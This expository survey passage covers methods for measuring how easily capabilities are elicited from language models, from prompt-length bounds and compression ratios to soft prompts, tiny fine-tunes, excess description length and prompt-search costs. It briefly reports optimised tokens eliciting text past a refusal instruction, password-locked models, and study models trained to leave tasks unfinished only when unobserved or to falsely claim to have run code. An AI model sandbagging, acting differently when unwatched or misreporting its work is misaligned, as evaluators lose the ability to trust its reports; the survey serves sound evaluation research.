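A prompt can be too short to contain the answers and still owe part of its score to the questions on which someone tuned it. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, use a classical bound on this effect. For a single prompt of *k* tokens, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

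$$\text{error on new questions}\ \le\ \text{observed error}+\sqrt{\frac{k\ln|V|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

If the search that produced C used the same 200 problems as the reported evaluation, the margin at 95 percent confidence is 53 percentage points, so an observed success rate of 80 percent would guarantee only 27 percent on new problems. With 2,000 problems, the margin shrinks to 17 points. But if the evaluator fixes the prompt first and then draws 200 new problems, the term with *k* disappears and the margin is 9 points. Using new problems is a much easier safeguard than keeping prompts short, and the length bound matters mainly when nobody can be sure that the problems are new.

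Akinwande and colleagues tested the bound on CLIP, a system that classifies images by matching them to short texts. Their search built a text for each category one token at a time, adding whichever token most improved accuracy on the training images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the resulting texts had an error rate of 2.3 percent on the training images and 2.8 percent on new ones. The bound based on the texts' length was 12.8 percent. Replacing the length term with the texts' improbability under a language model lowered the bound to 6.3 percent.

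They also ran the search on images with randomly changed labels. Accuracy on the training images fell along with accuracy on new ones, so the search couldn't find texts that encoded the false labels. These few short texts had to work for thousands of images at once, unlike the prompts in Bhargava and colleagues' search for single tokens. But the search was simple and the models were image classifiers, so a better optimiser on a language model might fit more noise.

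With few examples, the length bound often guarantees nothing. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, used at most 160 online comments, which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had to classify as hate speech or not. They scored prompts by their probability under a language model that had first been given a one-line description of the task. With this score, the error of the prompt "Is this hate speech?" was guaranteed to be at most 47 percent, at 90 percent confidence, and its test error was 11 percent. A long prompt tuned for accuracy alone did better on the training examples, but its bound was above 100 percent and its test error was 14 percent. Even the best guarantee was loose, but the prompt with the smaller bound also did better on new comments.

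No proof can remove the dependence on length for all models. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) construct a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and a set of questions for it. For almost any sample of those questions, some prompt makes the network answer the whole sample correctly and nearly all the other questions wrongly. Their formula gives a required length of 93 tokens for a sample of 200 questions, assuming a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a 95-point gap in accuracy. That network is an artificial worst case, but an evaluator who tunes a 600-token prompt like B on 200 problems can't rule out a similar failure by argument alone, and should test the prompt on new problems.

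### Prompts as programs

A prompt that contains no answers can still make a model produce thousands of correct ones, much as a short program can print a long text. The theory of program length dates from the 1960s. Its central quantity, *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string and then stops. In *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008), the simplest example is a string of 10,000 ones, which a one-line loop can print. A short program can also print the digits of π, even though they look random.

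Most strings can't be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself. There are fewer than $2^m$ programs shorter than $m$ bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Similarly, there are too few short prompts to reach most long texts.

Changing the programming language changes the complexity of a string by at most a constant, the length of a compiler that translates between the two languages. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but a compiler is far longer than a ten-token prompt. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore warn that the complexity of a single string means little as a number on its own. If we treat a model as the language and a prompt as the program, then "this ability takes 40 bits" applies only to the model on which it was measured.

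Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, which means no procedure can take an arbitrary string and return the length of its shortest program. Any program that prints the string gives an upper bound on that length. A longer search may lower the bound, but in general nobody can tell whether the bound has reached the minimum.

### Prompts that reproduce a text

The first measure to apply this idea directly to prompts came from research on memorisation. Courts and copyright holders want to know whether a model has stored a particular text, and the mere existence of a prompt that elicits the text is no evidence, since the prompt may be "repeat after me" followed by the text. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed comparing lengths. If *y* is the text and *x\** the shortest prompt that makes the model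 output exactly *y*, the *adversarial compression ratio* is

$$\mathrm{ACR}(M,y)=\frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

with both lengths in tokens. They count a training text as memorised if the ratio is above 1. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes the measure as a practical relative of Kolmogorov complexity.

To estimate the ratio, Schwarzschild and colleagues start with five random tokens and improve them with greedy coordinate gradient, the same token-swapping method Bhargava and colleagues used. If the resulting prompt works, they search again with one token fewer. If it fails, they restart with five more tokens and a longer run. The shortest prompt they find gives an upper bound on the minimum length, so the true ratio may be higher than the reported one.

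On the Pythia models, whose training data are public, the results looked sensible. The search found no prompt shorter than its target for any of 100 random token strings or for sentences from news articles published after training. With Pythia-1.4B, it found shorter prompts for almost half of a set of famous quotations. Wikipedia sentences fell between the news and the quotations.

The measure also showed that some fixes were superficial. A Llama 2 chat model with a hidden instruction not to give famous quotations refused an ordinary request for one, but a couple of optimised tokens still elicited it. In another model, which had supposedly unlearned the Harry Potter books, nearly as much of the text was compressible after the unlearning as before. *Obliviate* (2025), which presents an unlearning method, later applied the test to the opening sentences of Harry Potter to check whether the method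 had worked.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, then produced a counterexample. They ran the search on Llama 2 13B with a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. A 22-token prompt elicited the 23-token sentence, a ratio of 1.05. The prompt contained several of the sentence's own words, including "allowed", "worst" and "scenario", which the definition permits. They suggest adding a penalty for each token that the prompt shares with the target, but have not tested this.

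Their success rule was looser than the original. They required an average probability of 0.9 per token, which guarantees only about a 9 percent chance of producing the whole sentence, whereas Schwarzschild and colleagues required the exact text. But in 11 of 16 runs, the original code recorded a success even though the model didn't reproduce the target when it generated text.

The counterexample is less surprising when length is measured in bits. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000, so 22 tokens of arbitrary text can carry up to 329 bits, about three times as much as Brunson's 105-character sentence, which contains roughly 105 bits at one bit per character. It would not be very surprising if some 22-token string led to almost any sentence of that length, whether or not the model had stored it. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose token counts deliberately, because judges and other non-specialists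 can follow them, but a ratio slightly above 1 therefore proves very little. For English of this kind, the ratio would have to be above 3 before the prompt was certain to contain less information than the text.

Cooper and colleagues address this by running the same search on comparable texts that the model can't have seen, and claiming memorisation only when a text scores higher than those. For capabilities, the equivalent control is a search with wrong answers as targets.

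Even a very high ratio doesn't always indicate memorisation. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention the prompt "count from 1 to 1000", which makes a chat model write out a thousand numbers. They set such cases aside as a grey area because they were interested in creative works. These cases matter to capability evaluators, because a model with a skill can also produce a long, correct output from a short prompt. The ratio can't distinguish a skill from memorised text, but evaluators can do so by testing the model on new problems.

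### From one text to a whole task

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, extend program length from single texts to tasks. They define a task *T* by its possible inputs, a probability for each input and a rule that scores the outputs. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The *task complexity* at performance δ is the length of the shortest program *P* that scores at least δ:

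$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\,\mathrm{len}(P):\ \mathrm{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\,\}$$

The second version gives the program free access to a model's weights θ, the numbers that training has set:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\,\mathrm{len}(P):\ \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\,\}$$

Without a model, a program that solves school maths problems with 90 percent accuracy has to parse English, plan a solution and calculate it, so it is presumably very long. With a suitable model, the program may need only a prompt and a few lines of code to run the model. The difference between the two complexities is the information the model contains about the task. A trick like the invented prompt E wouldn't shorten the program, because one program has to handle every input, and a list of answers would make it long.

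The hypothesis in the paper's title is that a model learns nearly everything during *pre-training*, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, and that *post-training*, which turns it into an assistant, mostly elicits this knowledge. In the new terms, many tasks that are complex without the model can be done by short programs that use it.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for such programs for three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, all taken from the end of the main pre-training stage. The tasks were school maths problems (GSM8K), translation from English to French, and instructions with checkable rules such as "use only lowercase" (IFEval). They built three kinds of program:

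- Prompt programs contain a compressed prompt with worked examples, in some cases with an explanation of the task, and leave the weights alone.
- Data programs contain compressed training examples, and fine-tune the model on them before answering.
- Parameter programs contain the result of fine-tuning, usually a small set of extra weights called an adapter.

The length of a program is the size of its Python script plus the size of any data or weights it loads. Standard software libraries don't count, so someone could cheat by hiding the whole program in a library, as the paper notes. For each model and task, the team plotted length against score and kept the programs that no other program beat on both. The resulting curve shows how much each additional bit improves performance.

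The first few thousand bits improved performance the most. On the maths problems, the unaided models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent, and a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2 percent. Raising it another six points, to 78.4 percent, took a program of 151 kilobytes, about 275 times as large, and much larger programs hardly improved on that. In translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

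Prompts mostly occupy the shortest end of the curve, data programs the middle, and the longest programs are always adapters or other stored weights. So prompts are the shortest way to get part of the performance, and fine-tuning achieves more if the program may be longer. One reason prompts don't extend further along the curve is that the team added examples only until a single graphics card ran out of memory. Prompting may also have a more fundamental limit. Yu and colleagues prove that when a prompt is vastly longer than the answer, a transformer gives nearly the same answer to every question of the same length that ends in the same token, because the prompt leaves the question too little influence on the output. The theorem concerns extreme lengths, so it is unclear how close everyday prompts come to that limit.

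The invented prompts would all fall near the left edge of such a plot, and the short ones would be hard to tell apart because the script for running a prompt takes 3,704 bits by itself. Compared with that, the difference between 28 bits for D and 156 for C is negligible. If the 4,358-bit program was a prompt program, as the shortest ones mostly were, its prompt accounted for only about 650 bits. To compare short prompts, an evaluator has to leave out the script, which is reasonable as long as every prompt uses the same one.

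### What post-training changes

The same curves look very different after post-training. Before it, Olmo3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score and 25 million to reach its best score on instructions. After it, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) gave almost no further improvement. The best scores also rose. SmolLM3's best maths score went from 58.4 to 82.8 percent, so post-training did more than shorten the program needed to reach the same score.

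Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that both models' post-training included training data for these tasks, which may explain some of the collapse. This hardly matters for reachability, since a short prompt elicits the ability either way. But it weakens the inference that post-training does the same for abilities it didn't train.

The result also fits the small differences between prompts that Ku found on the law school test, since a prompt can add little if post-training has already done most of the adapting. A claim about prompt length has to specify which version of a model it concerns, because an ability that takes megabytes of information to reach in the pre-trained version may need only a plain request in the assistant.

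### Upper bounds, and the work of finding a program

Task complexity, like Kolmogorov complexity, cannot be computed, so every point on these curves is an upper bound, and some of the bounds are probably very loose. Before post-training, SmolLM3's maths score levelled off only at about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of a complete new set of its weights. But the compressed training data came to about 30 million bits. A program that stored this data and repeated the training would be more than a thousand times shorter and should in principle produce the same weights.

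An upper bound can show that a capability is easy to reach, but not that it is hard to reach, which is what a developer would like to know before publishing a model's weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest their measure for this purpose, because releasing a model that contains little information about a dangerous task doesn't make the task much easier. But the calculation also needs the length of the shortest program that works without any model. They found that too hard to estimate, so nobody can yet quantify how much a given model helps.

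The other limitation is that the measure counts only the finished program, not the work of finding it. The adapters were short, but the team trained them on as many as 395,000 examples. A short prompt can also take a lot of work to find. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a prompt of limited length reaches a given score is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

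For a searcher who guesses blindly, effort grows with length, because finding *b* unknown bits can take up to $2^b$ attempts. An outsider looking for the invented password D has to guess blindly, since failed guesses give no hint. Prompt C has 156 bits, far too many to guess blindly, but an automatic search found it because each failed string gave some indication of what to try next.

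## Estimating distance with soft prompts and small weight changes

In a search over strings, each failure gives only rough guidance about what to try next. Greedy coordinate gradient can only replace one vocabulary token with another, and there is rarely a token in exactly the direction of the model's gradient. An evaluator who doesn't require the input to consist of real tokens can follow the gradient directly.

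This is possible because a language model converts each token into a vector, its embedding, and computes everything else from the embeddings. A soft prompt is a sequence of extra vectors that sits among the embeddings and whose values the evaluator tunes. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, proposed soft prompts as a cheap way to adapt a model to a task. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses them to measure how far a model is from a target behaviour. The procedure has five steps:

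1. Insert *n* vectors into the model's input.
2. Run the model on a batch of task examples and calculate the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct token.
3. Hold the weights fixed, calculate how the loss depends on each number in the *n* vectors, and shift those numbers slightly in the direction that lowers it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then measure the loss on new examples.
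5. Start again with a different *n*.

Nordby defines the *conditional distance* between a model *M* and a task as the smallest number of soft tokens that brings the loss *L* on the task's examples *D* down to a threshold *T*:

$$C(M,D,T)=\min\{\,n:\ L(M,D,n)\le T\,\}$$

Many tasks have no obvious threshold. For those, Nordby uses the *distance to saturation*, the point at which another soft token no longer lowers the loss by more than a small amount ε:

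$$S(M,D)=\min\{\,n:\ L(M,D,n)-L(M,D,n+1)\le\epsilon\,\}$$

Nordby's paper prints the two losses in the opposite order. This must be a mistake, because any drop in the loss would then count as saturation.

A soft token can carry far more information than a real one. In the smallest model that Nordby tested, each soft token has 512 numbers, or 8,192 bits at 16 bits per number. That is nearly as much as the 9,366 bits that all 600 tokens of the invented prompt B can carry at most. A single soft token could in principle store the answers to the 200 invented maths problems, so the new examples in step 4 are essential.

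### Nordby's experiments

Nordby ran most of the tests on a single consumer graphics card, using three small models from Pythia, a family of open models from 2023. The table gives the loss on new examples for each number of soft tokens.

| Task and model | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a one-token string, 70m | 19.1 | 1.81 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Repeat a one-token string, 410m | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
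| Repeat a nine-token string, 410m | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Predict the token eight steps ahead, 410m | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Find a path across a grid, 410m | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict chess moves, 160m | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Predict ordinary text, 410m | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

With one soft token, the 410-million-parameter model repeated a one-token string with a probability of about 85 percent (a loss of 0.158), compared with 16 percent for the 70-million-parameter model (a loss of 1.81). Nordby takes this as a sign that the behaviour is easier to reach in the larger model. But the larger model's embeddings are twice as long, so its soft token also had twice as many numbers to tune.

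With a threshold of 0.01, the distance is at most four soft tokens for the one-token string and at most 64 for the nine-token string, "the great and terrible meowster jones". Some of that difference arises because the soft prompt has to convey the string itself as well as the instruction to repeat it.

Soft prompts didn't help Pythia predict ordinary text, the task it was trained on. Nordby expected this and included the task to check that the method doesn't find improvements everywhere.

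A short distance to saturation means little unless the loss at that point is low enough for the model to count as doing the task. On the eight-steps-ahead task, for example, the 410-million model barely improves after the first few soft tokens, so its distance to saturation is short. But its loss is still 7.10 at that point, so it gives the right token a probability of less than 0.1 percent. Nordby suspects that the soft prompt may only have pushed the model towards common words.

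In chess, the 70-million-parameter model's loss kept falling as the soft prompt grew to about 512 tokens, and the 160-million-parameter model was still improving slightly at 1,024. Even then, both struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby concludes that the models probably have no real chess ability, and that the soft prompts were using unrelated parts of the models to imitate the look of chess notation.

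Some of the results were artefacts of the training. A five-token string should be easier to repeat than a nine-token one, but with 64 soft tokens, the 70-million-parameter model had a loss of 0.32 on the shorter string and 0.005 on the longer one. Nordby saw sudden jumps and reversals during these runs and thinks better settings and more computation would have fixed them. On the grid task, 64 soft tokens did worse than 16 in both larger models, probably because Nordby had to stop training while the loss was still falling.

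Another experiment tested whether a soft prompt could undo chat training in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The chat version predicted ordinary text slightly worse than the original, with a loss of 2.3342 against 2.3097. When both versions were given 64 soft tokens, the gap shrank from 0.0245 to 0.0087, but the chat version still drifted into dialogue far more often than the original. It had also become more likely to go along with malicious instructions.

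### From a soft prompt to a wording

Every ordinary prompt is also a soft prompt, because its embeddings are among the vectors that the tuning could have reached. If eight ordinary tokens work, as in the invented prompt A, then eight soft tokens must be able to work too. The true soft distance $C_{\text{soft}}$ can therefore never exceed the length $C_{\text{words}}$ of the shortest ordinary prompt that works. But the evaluator doesn't know the true soft distance. She has only an estimate $\hat C$ from training runs, which may have missed a shorter solution:

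$$C_{\text{soft}}\le C_{\text{words}},\qquad C_{\text{soft}}\le \hat C$$

These two inequalities don't determine whether $\hat C$ is larger or smaller than $C_{\text{words}}$. A working soft prompt of one token proves that the true soft distance is at most one, but the shortest working sentence might have ten tokens or ten thousand, or there might be none. If soft prompts of up to 50 tokens all fail, this is evidence that no ordinary prompt of that length works either, but only to the extent that training would have found a working soft prompt if one existed. She can test this on a task for which she already knows a working prompt. If trained soft prompts can't match a known eight-token phrase, their failures on other tasks are very weak evidence that no ordinary prompt works.

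Reading the vectors as words doesn't help much. Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary tokens nearest to each tuned vector and found clusters of related words. When they tuned a prompt on a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of which concerned nature or science, the nearest tokens often included "science", "technology" and "engineering". But the sequences as a whole were hardly readable. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi et al., 2021) found that the nearest words can be irrelevant to the task or even contradict it. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) found that replacing the vectors with their nearest tokens and using those as the prompt eliminated the whole gain in performance.

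Training a model to translate soft prompts into text works better. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to do this for soft prompts of 20 tokens. Given a soft prompt for sorting news articles, the model listed the four correct categories, followed by some irrelevant ones such as "contracts" and "real estate". When used as prompts, the translations retained 32 percent of the soft prompts' performance on average.

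It may still be possible to reach the other 68 percent with words, because Kongsomjit and colleagues trained the translator to reproduce task descriptions, and a task's description isn't necessarily the best prompt for it. But the result does show that finding a soft prompt leaves most of the work of finding a good wording.

### Training a handful of parameters

An evaluator can also change the model's weights slightly instead of changing the input. Nordby avoids this because new weights may add an ability that no prompt could have elicited from the original model. This risk depends on the size of the change.

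Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, measured how performance grows with the number of trained parameters. Let $s_0$ be the score of the model after pre-training only, $s_{\text{full}}$ its score after fine-tuning all the weights on the task, and $s_k$ its score after training only *k* randomly chosen parameters. The measure is

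$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{s_k-s_0}{s_{\text{full}}-s_0}$$

For example, if the pre-trained model scores 20 and full fine-tuning raises it to 80, a score of 50 recovers half the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent. The pattern held across several kinds of task and several model families and sizes, including models trained to reason. These counts are upper bounds, because a better choice of parameters might have needed fewer.

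Part of the model's improvement in closing this gap comes from learning the expected answer format rather than from skill. Models that have only been pre-trained often fail because they don't use that format, which is partly why Vergara-Browne and colleagues could raise such models' maths scores so much with short programs.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that had already been through post-training. Their method, TinyLoRA, adds a combination of fixed random patterns to each of the model's weight matrices and trains only the numbers that set the strength of each pattern. Many matrices can share the same numbers, so 13 of them can change the whole network. Morris and colleagues trained these numbers with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each correct answer. This raised the model's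 score on the school maths test GSM8K from 76 to 91 percent with 13 parameters and to 95 percent with 120.

The size of this gain depends a lot on the baseline. For the same model and test, the paper also reports an untrained score of 88.2 percent, from another group's evaluation, and 91.8 percent after training 13 parameters on harder problems. That is a gain of less than four points instead of fifteen. The results on difficult maths are more convincing. Averaged over GSM8K and five harder tests, the score rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent with 13 parameters and to 55.2 percent with full fine-tuning, so the 13 parameters recovered about two thirds of the gap.

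At 16 bits each, 13 parameters hold 208 bits, only slightly more than the ceiling for the invented prompt C. That is too few to store the answers to a test with over a thousand questions, or much mathematics, so most of what the trained model used must have been in the original weights. A change this small could still combine existing skills in a new way. The argument doesn't apply to a full fine-tune, which changes billions of parameters, so an ability that appears only after full fine-tuning may well be new.

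A tiny weight change that elicits an ability shows that the model was close to it. But a weight change isn't an input, so it doesn't bound the length of a prompt that would elicit the ability, or show that such a prompt exists. It also doesn't rule out memorisation. Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models at every size, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pre-training may have included similar problems.

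### Why a failed fine-tune proves less than it seems to

The number of parameters needed also depends on how the evaluator trains them. When Morris and colleagues trained the same model to imitate written solutions, it reached only 83 percent with 13 parameters and 84 percent with 120. They suspect that imitation uses up the few parameters on the author's style, because nothing in the data distinguishes it from the steps that matter. A reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so a small update needs to store just what helps the model answer correctly.

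*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on just 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1 substantially improved the reasoning of the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct, but the 7-billion version improved little or got worse. Morris and colleagues improved that same 7-billion model with only 13 parameters, so an evaluator who saw only the fine-tuning result might have wrongly concluded that the model had no reasoning ability to bring out.

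The same problem affects developers who use fine-tuning to estimate an upper limit on what a model could do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists training on the dangerous task as one of two common ways to elicit capabilities for this purpose, and says the training can tune any part of the model or a soft prompt. If the model fails even after this training, developers infer that it would also fail under any prompt. That inference is reasonable when the training is known to work on similar models and tasks, but it is an empirical judgement, because no theorem guarantees that training elicits everything a prompt could.

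### Counting the bits that training adds

The number of trained parameters limits how much training could have added, but most parameters store far less than they could. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much the model absorbs from training.

Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. If the model gives the right answer a probability of *p*, Alice can send that answer to Bob in about −log₂ *p* bits, which is the model's loss on it. Both then train their copies on the answer in exactly the same way and move on to the next question. As the models improve, the messages get shorter. The total length is the sum of the losses $\ell_i$, each measured before the model trains on example *i*.

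Some of those bits would be necessary even with the finished model, because it still can't predict every answer perfectly. Subtracting them leaves the *excess description length*:

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i\;-\;n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average loss on new examples. Suppose two models each train on eight examples and finish with a test loss of 1 bit.

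| | Losses at first sight, in bits | Sum | Minus 8 × 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that has the skill | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 13 | EDL = 5 |
| Model that lacks the skill | 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 32 | EDL = 24 |

The two models started and finished at the same level, so testing them only before and after training would not reveal a difference. But the first reached its final level after training on one example, and the second only after seven.

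Random answers provide a useful check. If each answer is a coin flip, encoding it takes one bit when the model first sees it, and encoding a new one still takes one bit after training, so eight examples give 8 − 8 = 0. The model may have memorised all eight, but that doesn't help it with new questions. If memorisation makes it overconfident, the value can fall below zero.

One example can supply several bits even when its answer is just "yes" or "no", because an answer that the model thought very unlikely carries more than one bit. If only one of 1,024 equally plausible rules predicted the answer that Alice sends, that answer had a probability of 1/1,024, so sending it takes 10 bits and rules out every other rule. A model that already has a skill may only need to learn which of its skills the task requires, and one good example can be enough to show that.

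The measure depends on the training settings. With too low a learning rate, the model in the first row would improve slowly and could produce losses like those in the second, so a high value doesn't prove that an ability was missing. A model may also use its first bits to learn the layout of the answers, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, much as the success rule for the invented maths task ignores layout. Their analysis covers only training on examples with known answers, so it doesn't apply directly to the reinforcement learning that Morris and colleagues used.

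### Eliciting and teaching

*Bits That Count* (2026) used this measure to compare eliciting an ability that a model already has with teaching it a new one. Its tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits from one example were enough to reach a large part of the model's best performance.

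When training elicits an ability, each additional example adds less information than the one before, but when training teaches an ability, the information per example rises at first. This is because the model has to see several parts of the new skill before it can combine them. Donoway and colleagues saw both patterns in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion.

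Donoway and colleagues report that when they first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in ordinary notation, the information needed for a later task that relied on it fell by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the task became a case of eliciting rather than teaching. This is the strongest evidence that the measure tracks prior knowledge, because the experimenters knew what they had taught the model. For a commercial model, the evaluator has to infer from the curve what the model has learned.

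*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggests that the number of trained parameters may also help distinguish eliciting a capability from teaching one. Donoway and colleagues found that small adapters started to fall behind full fine-tuning once they had to absorb about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter when eliciting, but more than 1 bit per parameter when teaching.

### Checking weight changes against a prompt search

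None of this shows that abilities easy to bring out by training are also easy to reach by prompting. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing that in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They studied behaviours that a model can produce but rarely does, and compared training a small share of an adapter's parameters with training all of them.

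An earlier large-scale search by another team had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of each behaviour. Training 5 percent of the adapter's parameters produced 64 percent of the full effect for the false claims about code, and none of it for the other two behaviours. The results of the weight changes and the prompt search therefore agreed, but the comparison covered only three behaviours of one model.

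The method works only when the number of trained parameters is in a middle range. With too few, the model learns nothing, and with all of them it learns every behaviour, so the difference between behaviours disappears. The method also missed one of five small models that Kane and colleagues had trained to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers. That model had been trained to leave tasks unfinished, but it was slow to learn even this behaviour when they trained 5 percent of its parameters. They haven't established how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour.

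Even when the method works, it doesn't reveal the prompt. If an evaluator fine-tuned the locked copy of the model in the invented example, she would probably soon discover that it can do maths, since a small amount of fine-tuning has revealed hidden abilities in real password-locked models. But she wouldn't know the password D, and an outsider who could only type prompts would still have to guess it.

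## Measuring the cost of finding the prompt

How long such guessing takes is a matter of simple arithmetic. If each independent try works with probability *s*, a searcher needs 1/*s* tries on average, and the chance that at least one of *n* tries works is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

With a success probability of *s* = 0.01 per try, the first success takes 100 tries on average, but a search that stops after 100 tries has a 37 percent chance of finding nothing. A 95 percent chance of success requires 299 tries.

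An outsider guessing the invented password D can save effort by never repeating a guess. She will then need about 154 million guesses on average, half of the 26⁶ (about 309 million) possible passwords. If she knows the first three letters, only 17,576 passwords remain, and if she knows the whole password, she needs one guess. The model and the prompt are the same in every case, so the number of guesses means little without a description of the searcher.

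A try usually takes more than one query, because the searcher has to test each candidate prompt on several problems. With *m* problems per candidate, she needs about *m*/*s* queries on average. If *s* is 0.01, that is 20,000 queries with 200 problems per candidate and 1,600 with 16. But the shorter test is less accurate. A prompt that solves only half of all problems has about a 1 percent chance of solving at least 13 out of 16 and so passing the 80 percent rule. If only one candidate in a hundred really works, prompts that pass by luck could be about as common as good ones, so she has to retest any apparent success on new problems.

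### How an automatic search works

Guessing at random ignores whatever the failures reveal. Prompt optimisers are programs that use earlier results to decide what to try next. A well-known one is GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in *GEPA* (2025). It starts from a simple prompt and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the current pool and run it on three training examples.
2. Show a language model the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages, and ask it to rewrite the prompt.
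3. Run the new prompt on the same three examples.
4. If it does better than the old one, score it on a separate validation set and add it to the pool.

During the search, GEPA picks from all the prompts that are best on at least one validation example, not just the one with the best average. It drops one of these only if another prompt does at least as well on every example and better on some. This keeps the search from using its whole budget on small variations of one early success. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

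Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks, including competition maths, instruction following and questions that require several documents. Each search took between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts, where a rollout is one scored run of the system on one example. GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9 for Qwen3 8B and from 53.0 to 65.2 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, raised Qwen's average to only 48.9 with 24,000 rollouts, although it did better than GEPA on competition maths. With GEPA, GPT-4.1 Mini gained 31 points on one question-answering task but only 5 on instruction following.

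### Queries, computation, money and hours

The GEPA searches on GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 in total. A dollar figure sounds more concrete than a rollout count, but both measures are incomplete.

*Queries* are easy to count, but papers count them differently. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) counts only calls to the model under test, while *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) also counts calls to the model that writes the prompts. Queries also differ in size. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen et al., 2026) used GEPA to improve a system that searches documents and writes reports with citations, and its 240 rollouts took about 40 million tokens. Chen's tests of GEPA on shorter tasks used an average of 3,936 rollouts, which took the equivalent of only 28 million tokens, even though that figure includes the final test and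 counts each output token four times to reflect its price.

*Computation*, measured in tokens or processor hours, reflects the size of queries but not the price of the hardware. Chen removed the reinforcement learning that trains the prompt writer in an optimiser called StablePrompt. On a set of classification tasks, the simplified version was about as accurate and took 4.8 hours instead of 4.0, but it cost $1.93 instead of $5.96 because it could run on a cheaper graphics card.

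*Money* makes different resources comparable, but prices change, and spending more can't always make the search faster. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per query, 154 million guesses at the invented password D would cost about $154,000. If the provider allows only ten queries per second, they would also take nearly six months.

*Expert hours* matter most for prompts that people write themselves, and they are the hardest to measure. Lumer and colleagues tested a hand-written alternative to their optimised prompt. On 100 new tasks, it recovered about 57 percent of the optimised prompt's improvement, although the confidence interval for the alternative's gain included zero. They conclude that someone who writes down the rules gets most of the benefit. But they made the alternative by deleting memorised answers from the optimised prompt, so they already knew which rules to keep, and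 the test doesn't measure how long a person would need to think of them. Counting hours also leaves out training, such as the years the teacher spent learning maths before spending an afternoon on the invented prompt B.

### What the searcher needs to start with

A search that takes few queries can require a lot of preparation. Greedy coordinate gradient, the token-swapping search described in earlier sections, needs the model's weights to calculate gradients. GEPA only needs to run the model, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret.

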